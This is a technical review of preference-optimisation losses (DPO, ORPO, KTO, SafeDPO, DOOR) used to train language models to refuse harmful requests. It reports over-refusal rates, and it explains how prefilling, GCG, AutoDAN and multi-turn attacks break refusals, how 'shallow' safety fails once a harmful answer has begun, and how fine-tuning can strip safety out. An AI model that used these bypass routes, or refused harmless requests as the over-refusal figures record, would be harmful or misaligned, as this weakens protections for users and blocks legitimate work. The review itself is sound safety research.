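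CPO has no reference model and does not average log-probabilities over tokens, so differences in length can dominate its contrast term. If every token in both answers has a probability of 0.6, the short refusal is far more probable than the long harmful answer. With $\beta=0.1$, the contrast loss is about 0.0001, so CPO amounts to plain SFT on this pair. On a harmless prompt where a long, helpful answer should beat a short refusal, the same length effect puts the contrast term's gradient near its maximum. CPO was originally used for translation, where this problem would rarely have appeared because translations of one sentence are usually of similar length. Its designers were concerned with other problems in SFT, which *InPars+* lists as the limited quality of human translations and SFT's inability to reject errors in them.

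KTO is convenient when a developer has a log of refusals and harmful answers to different prompts but no matched pairs. Its gradient is strongest for answers near the threshold $z_0$ and shrinks on both sides. For a harmful answer whose $r_\theta$ is 4 above $z_0$, the gradient weight is 0.018, compared with a maximum of 0.25. DPO's weight approaches its maximum for a pair that is wrong by the same amount. KTO is therefore less affected by mislabelled data, but it does little to correct some of the answers that most need it.

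### How training can make both answers less probable

DPO and SimPO reward only a gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Training can therefore make both less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further, and the lost probability must go to other answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a drop in the probability of chosen answers "likelihood displacement". They consider it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, such as the same refusal in other words, and catastrophic if those answers mean the opposite.

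They produced the catastrophic kind by training models on one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while the probabilities of "No" and "Never" rose.

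The explanation is geometric. A language model turns the text so far into an internal vector and scores each candidate token by the dot product of that vector with the token's own vector. Training on a pair moves the internal vector towards the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. The first coordinate stands for agreement and the second for plainness. The chosen token, "No", is at (−1, 0.2), the rejected token, "Never", is at (−1.3, −0.5), and "Yes" is at (1, 0.3). "No" minus "Never" is (0.3, 0.7). Adding this difference to the internal vector lowers the score of "No" by 0.16 and raises that of "Yes" by 0.51. The subtraction cancels the negation that the two words share, and the result points towards agreement because "Never" is more negative than "No".

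Training also adjusts the tokens' own vectors, which favours the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that in this one-prompt setting, the chosen token's probability can fall only if the internal vector changes.

For longer answers, they derived a similarity score, CHES. Write $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of the internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

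A high score predicts displacement. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group of pairs scored, the more probability its chosen answers lost. The number of text edits between the two answers barely predicted this loss. The score also tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer than the chosen one, as it usually is in refusal pairs.

### When training to refuse produced compliance

Razin and colleagues then tested DPO on two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the benchmark SORRY-Bench. A judge model marked refusals as better than non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. The training's only aim was to increase refusals.

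Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal to favour a very similar one, much as it had lowered the probability of "Never" to favour "No". Training only on pairs of two non-refusals had the same effect on refusal rates.

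Better data solved the problem, as training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates. DPO also caused no displacement on a separate set of human-labelled SORRY-Bench answers from a range of models. The finding therefore applies to DPO on near-identical pairs in small models from 2024, and it gives no reason to expect DPO to fail on every safety dataset. But developers who train an already cautious model on its own outputs will end up with many near-identical pairs unless they filter them out.

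Adding an imitation term to DPO also prevented the fall in refusals, though it raised them less than filtering did. The reason is visible in the gradient. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. For a small training step on one pair, a pure contrast loss such as DPO changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

$$\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$$

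which is negative whenever the two gradients overlap enough. An imitation term with weight $\lambda$ adds $\lambda\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, which is never negative.

ORPO has this protection built in. With the weights from the worked example ($\lambda=0.2$ and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4), the change in the chosen answer is proportional to

$$1.154\,\lVert g_w\rVert^2-0.103\,\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$$

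The refusal would become less probable only if the overlap were more than 11 times $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, whereas with DPO the overlap only has to be more than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. Averaging over tokens also helps, since it stops a rejected answer from having a large gradient just because it is long.

This argument considers one pair at a time, but pairs affect each other. In Hong and colleagues' run on Mistral with $\lambda=1.0$, the chosen answers did become less likely. Razin and colleagues also left ORPO to future work, so the claim that it resists this failure rests on the formula and on experiments with DPO. Alfano and colleagues make the same claim about ORPO's imitation term, also based on the form of the loss. Still, this is the best argument for the imitation term, which is the part of ORPO that critics blame. Without a term like it, training a model to refuse can teach it to comply.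 Outside safety, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends RPO, a loss with an imitation term, where DPO has damaged a model's fluency.

### DOOR: imitation and unlearning

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, reached a similar diagnosis by asking how strongly DPO pushes a refusal up. With $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for each answer, the weight of that push is proportional to

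$$\frac{\rho(y_l)^\beta}{\rho(y_w)^\beta+\rho(y_l)^\beta}$$

The weight starts at 0.5. Suppose training makes the harmful answer $e^{10}$ times less probable and leaves the refusal's probability unchanged. With $\beta=0.5$, the value Zhao and colleagues used, the weight falls to 0.007, so DPO almost stops training the model on the refusal before the model has learned it. Zhao and colleagues also object that DPO does nothing to hold down the probability of answers outside the pairs, which may rise as a side effect.

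Their alternative, DOOR (dual-objective optimisation for refusal), drops the comparison between the two answers. Its first loss term is SFT on the refusal, with a weight fixed at 1, as in ORPO's imitation term. The second penalises only the harmful answer, measured against a reference model. DOOR also changes the data by placing the first few tokens of a harmful answer after the prompt and training the model to refuse from there. In the example of the neighbour's illness, the input might be the question followed by "First, ring the clinic and say", and the training target would be the refusal. A further SFT term on ordinary harmless examples preserves general ability.

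A variant, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". It finds these tokens by comparing each token's probability under the reference model and under a model already trained for safety, for instance with DPO.

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, then attacked the trained models in four ways. Prefilling starts the model's answer with harmful text. GCG and AutoDAN search automatically for text that breaks a model's refusals, and were tested on requests from HarmBench, which was not in the training data. Multi-turn attacks approach a harmful request gradually over a conversation. The table gives attack success rates for Llama in per cent.

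| Training | Prefilling | GCG, HarmBench | AutoDAN, HarmBench | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 |
| SFT | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 |

SFT, DPO and DOOR all used the harmful beginnings here, so those can't explain the differences between them. SFT easily beat DPO on prefilling and matched it on the unfamiliar requests. Adding DOOR's penalty on harmful answers improved results on those requests further, so both parts of DOOR contributed. After a harmful beginning, the DPO model gave the refusal a lower probability than the original model did.

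The out-of-distribution gains are fairly narrow. GCG and AutoDAN usually work by getting a model to begin its answer compliantly, which is close to what the model saw in training. Multi-turn attacks work differently, and DOOR barely helped Llama resist them. On Gemma, DOOR did worse than DPO, with multi-turn attacks succeeding 52.5% of the time compared with 44.6%. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because the training data lacks long conversations. W-DOOR reduced the rate on Gemma to 34.7%, perhaps because its weighting encourages refusal after a longer stretch of harmful text.

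The over-refusal figures for DOOR are hard to interpret. On XSTest, Llama trained with DOOR refused 40.7% of the time, compared with 40.9% for the original Llama and 45.6% for the version trained with DPO. The original model's rate is so high that the count probably includes XSTest's unsafe prompts, which make up 200 of its 450 prompts.

### SafeDPO: correcting which answer wins

An imitation term can protect a model only if the chosen answer is safe. In datasets such as PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators judge helpfulness and safety separately, and the more helpful answer to a dangerous question is often the unsafe one. A model trained with ORPO on the helpfulness labels would learn to imitate that unsafe answer.

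*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) corrects the pairs before applying DPO. Each answer has a label $h$, which is 1 if the answer is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The method keeps a pair unchanged if the preferred answer is safe, swaps the two answers if only the preferred one is unsafe, and drops the pair if both are unsafe.

These rules follow from a stricter version of the RLHF problem, in which the model must give unsafe answers zero probability. Kim and colleagues set the reward of every unsafe answer to minus infinity. Any safe answer then beats any unsafe one, and DPO's usual derivation goes through. They also add a safety margin $\Delta$ to the loss:

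$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(y_w)-r_\theta(y_l)-(h_l-h_w)\Delta\big)$$

The margin applies only to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and makes training push the two further apart. It provably leaves the ideal solution unchanged, though in practice a very large value ($\Delta=50$) made the model less helpful.

SafeDPO was compared on XSTest with DPO trained on the same data but different labels, and with SafeRLHF, an online method that uses separate models for reward and harm.

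| Method | Safe answers to unsafe prompts (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 14.5 | 0 |
| DPO, only pairs with a safe winner | 26.5 | 0.4 |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 81.5 | 4 |
| SafeRLHF | 84.5 | 3.2 |
| SafeDPO | 100 | 12.4 |

Removing the pairs in which an unsafe answer wins achieved little. In those pairs, the harmful answer is the tempting one, and SafeDPO reverses them instead of discarding them. Even without a margin, a high share of its answers to held-out PKU-SafeRLHF prompts were safe. Its perfect score on XSTest came with three times the over-refusal of DPO with harmlessness labels, so it is more cautious but not clearly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Human annotators likewise rated its answers to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts much safer than those of the SFT model (0.943 against 0.43) but less helpful (0.499 against 0.868).

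SafeDPO's loss still only contrasts the preferred and rejected responses, and relabelling doesn't remove pairs of two similar refusals, so likelihood displacement could still occur. Relabelling would work equally well as preparation for ORPO, where it would also correct which responses the imitation term trains the model to copy.

### Do these losses measure the distance between safe and unsafe answers?

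*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why some losses make models safer than others. It shows that minimising certain losses amounts to estimating a divergence between two probability distributions, one that produces the good answers in the training data and one that produces the bad answers. A divergence measures how different two distributions are.

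KTO gives the simplest case. Total variation, a divergence that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, is the largest value that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[T(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[T(x,y)]$$

can reach for any scoring function $T$ with values between −½ and ½. Set $T=\sigma(r_\theta-z_0)-\tfrac12$, and KTO's loss over the whole dataset, with good and bad answers weighted equally, is exactly 1 minus this expression. A sufficiently flexible model that minimises the loss therefore finds the best $T$, and its final loss is 1 minus the total variation. BCO, a relative of KTO that uses logarithms, estimates another standard divergence, Jensen–Shannon. For DPO there is only a bound. In simulations, the quantity DPO estimates levelled off early as two distributions moved apart, so Haldar and colleagues expect it to separate safe from unsafe answers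 less well. They also built a new loss, KLDO, from a third divergence, Kullback–Leibler.

The experiments partly support the theory. On Mistral-7B, harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection succeeded 87.7% of the time after DPO, 40.4% after KTO, 3.1% after BCO and 1.9% after KLDO. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, DPO (6.2%) did better than KTO (13.3%) and KLDO (10.8%). Across the trained models, greater separation between harmful and safe prompts in the internal representations was associated with lower attack success, but the correlation was only −0.44.

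The data again mattered as well as the loss. Haldar and colleagues compared ordinary preference pairs with pairs in which the rejected answer to every harmless prompt was a refusal, which showed the model when refusing is wrong. Training on the second kind lowered the attack success rate on Llama-3.2-1B for all four losses. The rate fell from 32.1% to 13.3% with KTO and from 8.8% to 6.2% with DPO.

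The theory doesn't cover ORPO, which Haldar and colleagues mention only as related work. Their theorems measure each answer against a reference model, which ORPO doesn't have. ORPO's contrast term resembles DPO's, so on its own it might share DPO's early levelling-off. But with the imitation term added, the minimum of the combined loss no longer estimates any divergence in their account. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) has since extended the approach to online reinforcement learning, in experiments on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

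## Does ORPO teach reasons for refusing, or only how refusals look?

None of these losses includes a reason for refusing. In the pair about the neighbour's illness, the training data mark declining as better but don't explain why. Critics infer that the model learns only how refusals look. But the model may also learn to refuse because of what makes the request harmful, even though the data don't state it.

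### What internalising a safety rule would mean

"Internalise" is a vague word, so it needs tests. A model has internalised a safety rule to the extent that:

- **Its decision follows the features that make a request harmful.** An assistant that won't send the medical-leave list to a supplier should still send the supplier a delivery schedule.
- **Its decision survives changes of wording.** Asking about the neighbour's illness as a scene for a screenplay shouldn't get the receptionist trick out of the model.
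- **It applies the rule to new combinations.** The assistant should hesitate over the leave list even if its training never put that list and a supplier in the same request.

A model can pass these tests to different degrees, and can do well on one and badly on another. For example, an assistant that blocked every email to a supplier would refuse every rewording of the harmful request, but it would also wrongly block the delivery schedule. The tests don't require the model to explain itself, because a model might write a good paragraph about medical privacy and then send the list anyway.

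### The weight of the imitation term

The simplest argument for the critics is that the imitation term dominates the gradient when $\lambda$ is small, as in the worked example, so ORPO is mostly SFT, which trains a model to copy text.

SFT does copy answers, but it copies them *given prompts*. Suppose half the training prompts are harmful and their chosen answers begin with "Sorry", while the answers to the other half begin with "Here". A model that ignores the prompt can do no better than give each opening a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693 on that token. A model that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart can bring the loss close to zero. So the imitation term rewards the model for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, by whatever features work. Copying can also teach very general things. Base models gained nearly all their knowledge, including which information clinics keep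 confidential, by predicting the next token of other people's text.

The opening token of a refusal can affect training more than its share of the answer suggests. ORPO averages its loss over the answer, so the opening makes up only 1% of the terms in a 100-token refusal, and the rest might teach only tone. But the push on a token's score before the softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities) is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives the token. A token at 0.05 therefore gets 19 times the push of a token at 0.95. Once a refusal has begun, a base model can predict the rest fairly easily, so the later tokens tend to get smaller pushes.

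Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) formalise this in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They prove that if the base model is almost certain of every token after some position, the gradient from those later tokens almost vanishes at the start of training, under both SFT and DPO. Their proof doesn't cover ORPO, but the same reasoning applies because ORPO's gradient is a weighted sum of the same token-level terms. In practice, the effect is weaker than the theorem describes. On 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, next-token probabilities from Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B rose sharply after the opening, but Lyu and colleagues describe values of around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language. At 0.5, a token still gets about half of the maximum gradient.

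So a good share of the training signal goes to the few tokens that determine whether the model refuses. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ORPO mainly teaches tone. If the imitation term were the problem, we would expect DPO, which has no imitation term, to give more robust refusals than SFT. But in the DOOR experiments, SFT resisted prefilling much better than DPO did.

### Labels that fit more than one rule

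A better argument is that labels without reasons are consistent with more than one rule. For example, the refusal to help with the neighbour's illness fits both a rule to refuse any request that contains the words "neighbour" and "illness" and a rule to refuse if an answer would expose someone's private information.

| Request | Keyword rule | Privacy rule |
|---|---|---|
| How can I find out what illness my neighbour has? | refuse | refuse |
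| What can I cook for a neighbour who is getting over an illness? | refuse | answer |
| How do I get the clinic to tell me why Mrs Lind is off work? | answer | refuse |

If the training data contain only the top row and some unrelated harmless prompts, both rules fit perfectly, and the loss does not favour the privacy rule. A model that learned the keyword rule would look safe on any test drawn from the same data, but outside that data it would refuse the cook and help the snoop.

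ORPO's rejected answers show the model what harmful help looks like, which SFT doesn't. But they don't teach it which rule to follow, because both rules lead to the same choice in every training pair.

The argument is correct, but it applies to every method that learns from labelled examples. DPO uses the same pairs. In RLHF, the reward model also learns from comparisons without reasons, so it can learn the keyword rule and train the language model to follow it. The remedy is to add examples on which the rules give different answers, such as the cooking question with a helpful answer marked as chosen and a refusal marked as rejected. Such pairs lowered attack success in Haldar and colleagues' experiments. Adding written reasons may also narrow down which rule the model learns, although a model can imitate the look of a reason too.

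When several rules fit the training data, the loss alone can't show which one a model has learned. Which one it learns depends partly on what it already represents. A network trained from scratch would learn to match two words much more easily than to judge privacy. Pretraining includes a lot of text about clinics, gossip and confidentiality, so a pretrained model may learn the privacy rule nearly as easily as the word match.

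### Refusals decided in the first few tokens

Critics most often cite evidence from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which calls safety training "shallow" if it changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of the answer.

On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a version of Gemma-7B opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Forcing base models with no safety training to start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Base models already continue a refusal once it has begun, so a model needs to learn little more than when to produce a stock opening.

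To find out whether safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues fed harmful prompts and harmful answers to chat models and to their base versions, and measured how far the two models' predictions differed at each token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before token $k$. This Kullback–Leibler divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. As the researchers forced the chat models to start with more tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

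This is a failure on the test of rewording and format, but it isn't specific to ORPO. The best-known example of shallow safety, Llama-2-7B-Chat, was trained with RLHF, a form of online reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues explain why both SFT and RLHF allow it. People who write answers for SFT don't naturally write one that starts to help and then refuses. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers the model itself generates, and if those always open with a refusal, there is almost never a harmful opening to penalise.

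A decision made at the first token can still be nuanced, because the model processes the whole prompt before it produces any of the answer. The opening can therefore depend on anything in the prompt, including who would receive the leave list. Shallow safety describes how long a refusal holds once someone interferes with the answer, not whether the model had good grounds for refusing.

Work on models' internal activations supports this distinction. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reading the activations there. These separated harmful from harmless content more and more clearly as the answer went on. The models kept writing harmful text even though their activations distinguished it from harmless text, so they lacked a link between detecting harm and stopping.

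The depth of safety training also depends on the data. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces shallowness to a learning signal that fades at later tokens, much as Lyu and colleagues do. But in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), presenting DPO's training data in stages strengthened the suppression of unsafe tokens well past the opening. At positions 20 to 100, average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 with standard DPO to 9.0. If the same loss can produce shallow or deeper safety, then ORPO's formula doesn't determine the depth either. In Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, calls deep alignment necessary for more robust defences but not sufficient.

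### How to look for refusal inside a model

These arguments don't establish what ORPO changes inside a model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) makes the most direct attempt to find out, using refusal directions and activation patching.

A language model passes each token's vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. The vector after each layer is called an activation. To get a refusal direction, researchers average a layer's activations over many harmful prompts, average them again over harmless prompts, and subtract:

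$$r^{(l)}=\bar h^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Nguyen and colleagues did this with 256 pairs of prompts, and scaled the result by the typical size of activations in that layer so they could compare layers. They then compared the directions in differently trained models using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

A refusal direction reflects any average difference between the harmful and harmless prompts. If the harmful prompts mention weapons and the harmless ones mention recipes, vocabulary is part of that difference. Finding a clean direction therefore doesn't show whether the model responds to harm or to words associated with it. To find out, researchers would need prompts like the soup and clinic questions above, where harmful requests lack those words or harmless requests contain them.

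Activation patching tests causes. Researchers run the model on a harmful prompt, replace the activation at one place with the activation from a harmless prompt, and see how the answer changes. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the lead of the most probable refusal token over the most probable compliance token, measured in scores before the softmax. The effect of the replacement is

$$\Delta=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{patched}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}}$$

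Suppose the refusal token leads by 4 on the harmful prompt and trails by 2 on the harmless one. If replacing one MLP's output cuts the lead from 4 to 1, then $\Delta=(1-4)/(-2-4)=0.5$, and that MLP was supporting the refusal. If the lead instead grows to 5.2, $\Delta$ is −0.2, and the MLP was weakening the refusal. Because $\Delta$ compares only two tokens, it can measure the decision to refuse but not how well a refusal would hold later in the answer.

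### SFT, ORPO and written reasons compared from the inside

Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, each in three ways: SFT, ORPO, and reasoning-augmented SFT, which puts reasons written by GPT-4o before each answer. They fine-tuned all the weights for three passes over the data.

ORPO and SFT used different data, although the paper describes the data as matched. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails. ORPO needs preference pairs, so it used 11,179 prompts derived from BeaverTails. It therefore used far more safety data and far fewer ordinary instructions, and any difference between ORPO and SFT could come from the data rather than the loss.

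In all three models, the refusal directions of SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to that of reasoning-augmented SFT. In Gemma, the similarity between SFT and ORPO was still 0.72 in the late layers. SFT and ORPO were closer even though they differed in both loss and data, while SFT and reasoning-augmented SFT differed only in the written reasons.

This seems to support the critics, since ORPO resembles plain imitation more than training on reasons. If SFT is superficial, perhaps ORPO is too. But there are at least two other explanations. One is that Nguyen and colleagues gave ORPO's contrast term a weight of $\lambda=0.1$. Hong and colleagues found that, at this weight, ORPO failed to make rejected answers less probable on Mistral. A run with so little contrast should resemble SFT, but a run with $\lambda=1$ might not.

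The other explanation is timing. Researchers usually measure a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. At that point, a model trained with SFT or ORPO is about to refuse or comply, while a model trained to write reasons first is about to start reasoning, whether it will later refuse or comply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports that when a model learns to write an assessment before it decides, the change from training is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades. So the different direction might mean only that the decision comes later. In Qwen, the direction's size peaked in the middle layers after SFT and ORPO but rose gradually after reasoning-augmented SFT, which fits a later decision as well as it fits a better-founded judgement.

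The patching results were less clear-cut. The table shows the main effects Nguyen and colleagues report for single components. A positive number means the component supports refusal.

| Model | SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | One attention head in layer 30 dominates (−0.33) | The layer 31 MLP dominates (+0.90); same head −0.20 | Spread over many MLPs; same head −0.15 |
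| Gemma | All components similar (+0.24 to +0.47) | Uneven MLPs (−0.44 in layer 39, +0.25 in layer 37); heads near zero | All components similar (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen | MLPs in the top layers support refusal | The layer 31 MLP opposes refusal (−0.36) | MLPs lead (+0.48 in layer 32); strongest head +0.19 |

ORPO and SFT look the same in Gemma, but in Llama SFT relies on a single head while ORPO relies on many MLPs. The ranking of components was also rather unstable in Gemma. Across resampled prompts, rankings correlated at only 0.45 for SFT and 0.39 for ORPO, against 0.93 for reasoning-augmented SFT. If all the effects are about the same size, small changes will reorder them, so some of this instability is expected. Between two runs of the same ORPO-trained Gemma under matched conditions, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

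Nguyen and colleagues argue that these structures explain which attacks succeed, but the Gemma results don't fit. They say attention heads are sensitive to particular words, so a model whose refusals depend on heads is easier to fool with role-play and similar reframing. That would be an advantage for ORPO in Llama, where it relied on the head less than SFT did. In Gemma, however, SFT and ORPO produced the same evenly spread structure, yet only the SFT version was vulnerable to reframing.

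They also note that replacing activations in the first layer already affected refusal in almost every model, and they take this as a sign that pretraining had supplied concepts of harm. But at the first layer the model has done little more than look up the words of the prompt, so the effect fits a response to wording at least as well.

### Is there a three-way trade-off?

Nguyen and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a multiple of the refusal direction to a model's activations while it answers. This tests whether the direction controls refusal, and whether refusal can be changed without damaging the model's other behaviour.

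Steering worked fairly well in Gemma. Steering the ORPO version away from refusal cut its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 31.2% to 20.4%, and successful attacks rose only marginally. Accuracy on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed between 45% and 47%. In Llama, steering towards refusal broke the model. At a strength of 10, MMLU accuracy fell to zero in the SFT and ORPO versions and to 4% in the version trained with reasoning-augmented SFT. Before steering, these versions scored only 28.5% to 35.5%, where guessing gives about 25%, but a score of zero means that the models had stopped giving usable answers.

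The effect of steering also depended on which layers were steered. The researchers call the layers in which the refusal direction is largest "recognition" layers, and those in which patching has the largest effect "execution" layers. For Gemma with reasoning-augmented SFT, steering the recognition layers lowered attack success by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the execution layers. The recognition layers also came earlier in the network, so steering them left more layers in which the change could take effect. The model may first notice harm and then act on it, as the names suggest, but this result doesn't establish that. Steering single attention heads mostly failed. In Gemma, other components seemed to make up for the change, and Llama's output became repetitive.

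Nguyen and colleagues conclude from these results that safety training faces a "trilemma". They have three goals: refusal should be spread over many components, steering towards safety should leave general ability intact, and small, local edits should be enough to correct mistakes. None of their three training methods achieved all three.

That much matches their results, but "trilemma" suggests that the three aims conflict, and the experiments don't show that. Three methods tested on three models of similar size could each fall short for unrelated reasons. They also apply their criteria inconsistently. They fault reasoning-augmented SFT for the overhead of writing out reasons, which isn't among the three aims. They fault ORPO on the second aim because it over-refuses, but they define that aim in terms of steering and general ability, and the ORPO version of Gemma kept its ability when steered.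 Their summary of behaviour is also unreliable, because it credits reasoning-augmented SFT with the largest reduction in attack success, while ORPO had the lowest attack success rate in every comparison. They never tested preference training on answers that contain reasons, which is the obvious candidate for doing better.

The solid evidence from the models' internals on whether they only imitate refusals is that written reasons changed the refusal direction more than switching from SFT to ORPO did. The prompts were straightforward harmful and harmless requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the models was responding to harm itself or to the words used.

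### Does ORPO overfit to surface patterns?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of ORPO most explicitly in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. They compared six fine-tuning methods (four forms of SFT, plus DPO and ORPO) for restoring safety to chat models that had lost it. DPO did best overall, though it somewhat reduced the models' general ability. They argue that ORPO's token-level imitation "tends to overfit to surface-level linguistic patterns" in the training answers, while DPO, which only compares answers, learns the preference for safety behind them.

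Zhang and colleagues measured the ranking, but their explanation for it is conjecture. They didn't vary the wording of test prompts while keeping the harm fixed, or do anything else that would separate surface patterns from an underlying preference. Their only evidence from inside the models is a layer-by-layer visualisation of predictions for a single prompt, and it shows models that had lost their safety, not models that had regained it.

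ORPO may do badly simply because it learns from mediocre examples. Zhang and colleagues' description of the datasets they used to restore safety suggests this, since the chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one and may not be very safe. ORPO's imitation term trains the model to copy that answer anyway, whereas DPO only trains it to prefer the answer to a worse one. If so, relabelling or filtering the pairs would help. Zhang and colleagues also found that the categories of harm in which a restored model stayed weak depended mainly on the dataset and little on the method, which is another sign that the problem is in the data.

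Zhang and colleagues also report that ORPO was the most effective of the six methods at removing safety. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ORPO changes only a model's surface behaviour. They describe ORPO as reconfiguring the model's internal processing when it removes safety, and argue that the training signal is clearer in that case. If they are right, how deeply ORPO changes a model depends on the data, and its loss function does not inherently limit it to superficial changes.

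DPO does not always outperform ORPO, either. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on two versions of Llama-3-8B, one specialised in medicine and the other in finance. They trained each version with ORPO and, separately, with DPO on 7,000 examples from HH-RLHF. They measured the percentage of safe answers to harmful prompts from BeaverTails and from the red-teaming part of HH-RLHF, where people had tried to provoke harmful answers.

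| Training | Medicine, BeaverTails | Medicine, HH-RLHF | Finance, BeaverTails | Finance, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 29.7 | 79.7 | 53.0 |
| DPO | 68.5 | 39.6 | 68.5 | 35.1 |
| ORPO | 81.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 49.6 |

ORPO beat DPO in every column. We wouldn't expect this if contrast taught the preference and imitation taught only the surface, at least on BeaverTails, which wasn't the source of the training data. Neither method performed impressively, and DPO worsened the finance model's results. The two rankings don't contradict each other, because Thakkar and colleagues started from specialised models and Zhang and colleagues from chat models that had lost their safety. But together they rule out the simple claim that DPO teaches substance and ORPO teaches style.

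### Persona drift and distance between weights

Nguyen and colleagues also cite Thakkar and colleagues for the claims that models trained with ORPO resist "persona drift" (a change in the character a model displays) and that the geometry of these models' weights may explain why they generalise less. Thakkar and colleagues didn't measure persona drift, so the citation doesn't support the first claim.

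In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on harmless tasks such as school mathematics, using six training objectives and up to 800,000 tokens of data. They then asked the models questions that probe for Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic traits. With 400,000 tokens or more, SFT and DPO made the models more likely to give answers that matched these traits, and the increase was largest for SFT. ORPO produced no statistically significant change at any amount of data.

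Vennemeyer and colleagues hypothesise that ORPO's imitation term anchors the model to its original task while the contrast term keeps safe and unsafe answers apart. Imitation alone can't be enough, since SFT uses only imitation and drifted the most. ORPO may also have drifted less because it learned less. With 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the ORPO-trained Llama-3.1-8B reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for a variant of SFT that adds instructions to misbehave to some training prompts. The ORPO loss they print also has plain log-probabilities where the odds should be, which makes it closer to CPO. If their code follows the formula, the result is only weak evidence about the odds ratio.

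A stable persona doesn't show that a model's refusals are well-founded. The persona questions contain no harmful requests, and Vennemeyer and colleagues warn against treating stability on them as proof that alignment as a whole has survived. Still, we might expect a method that only changed the model's style to shift its persona, and ORPO didn't.

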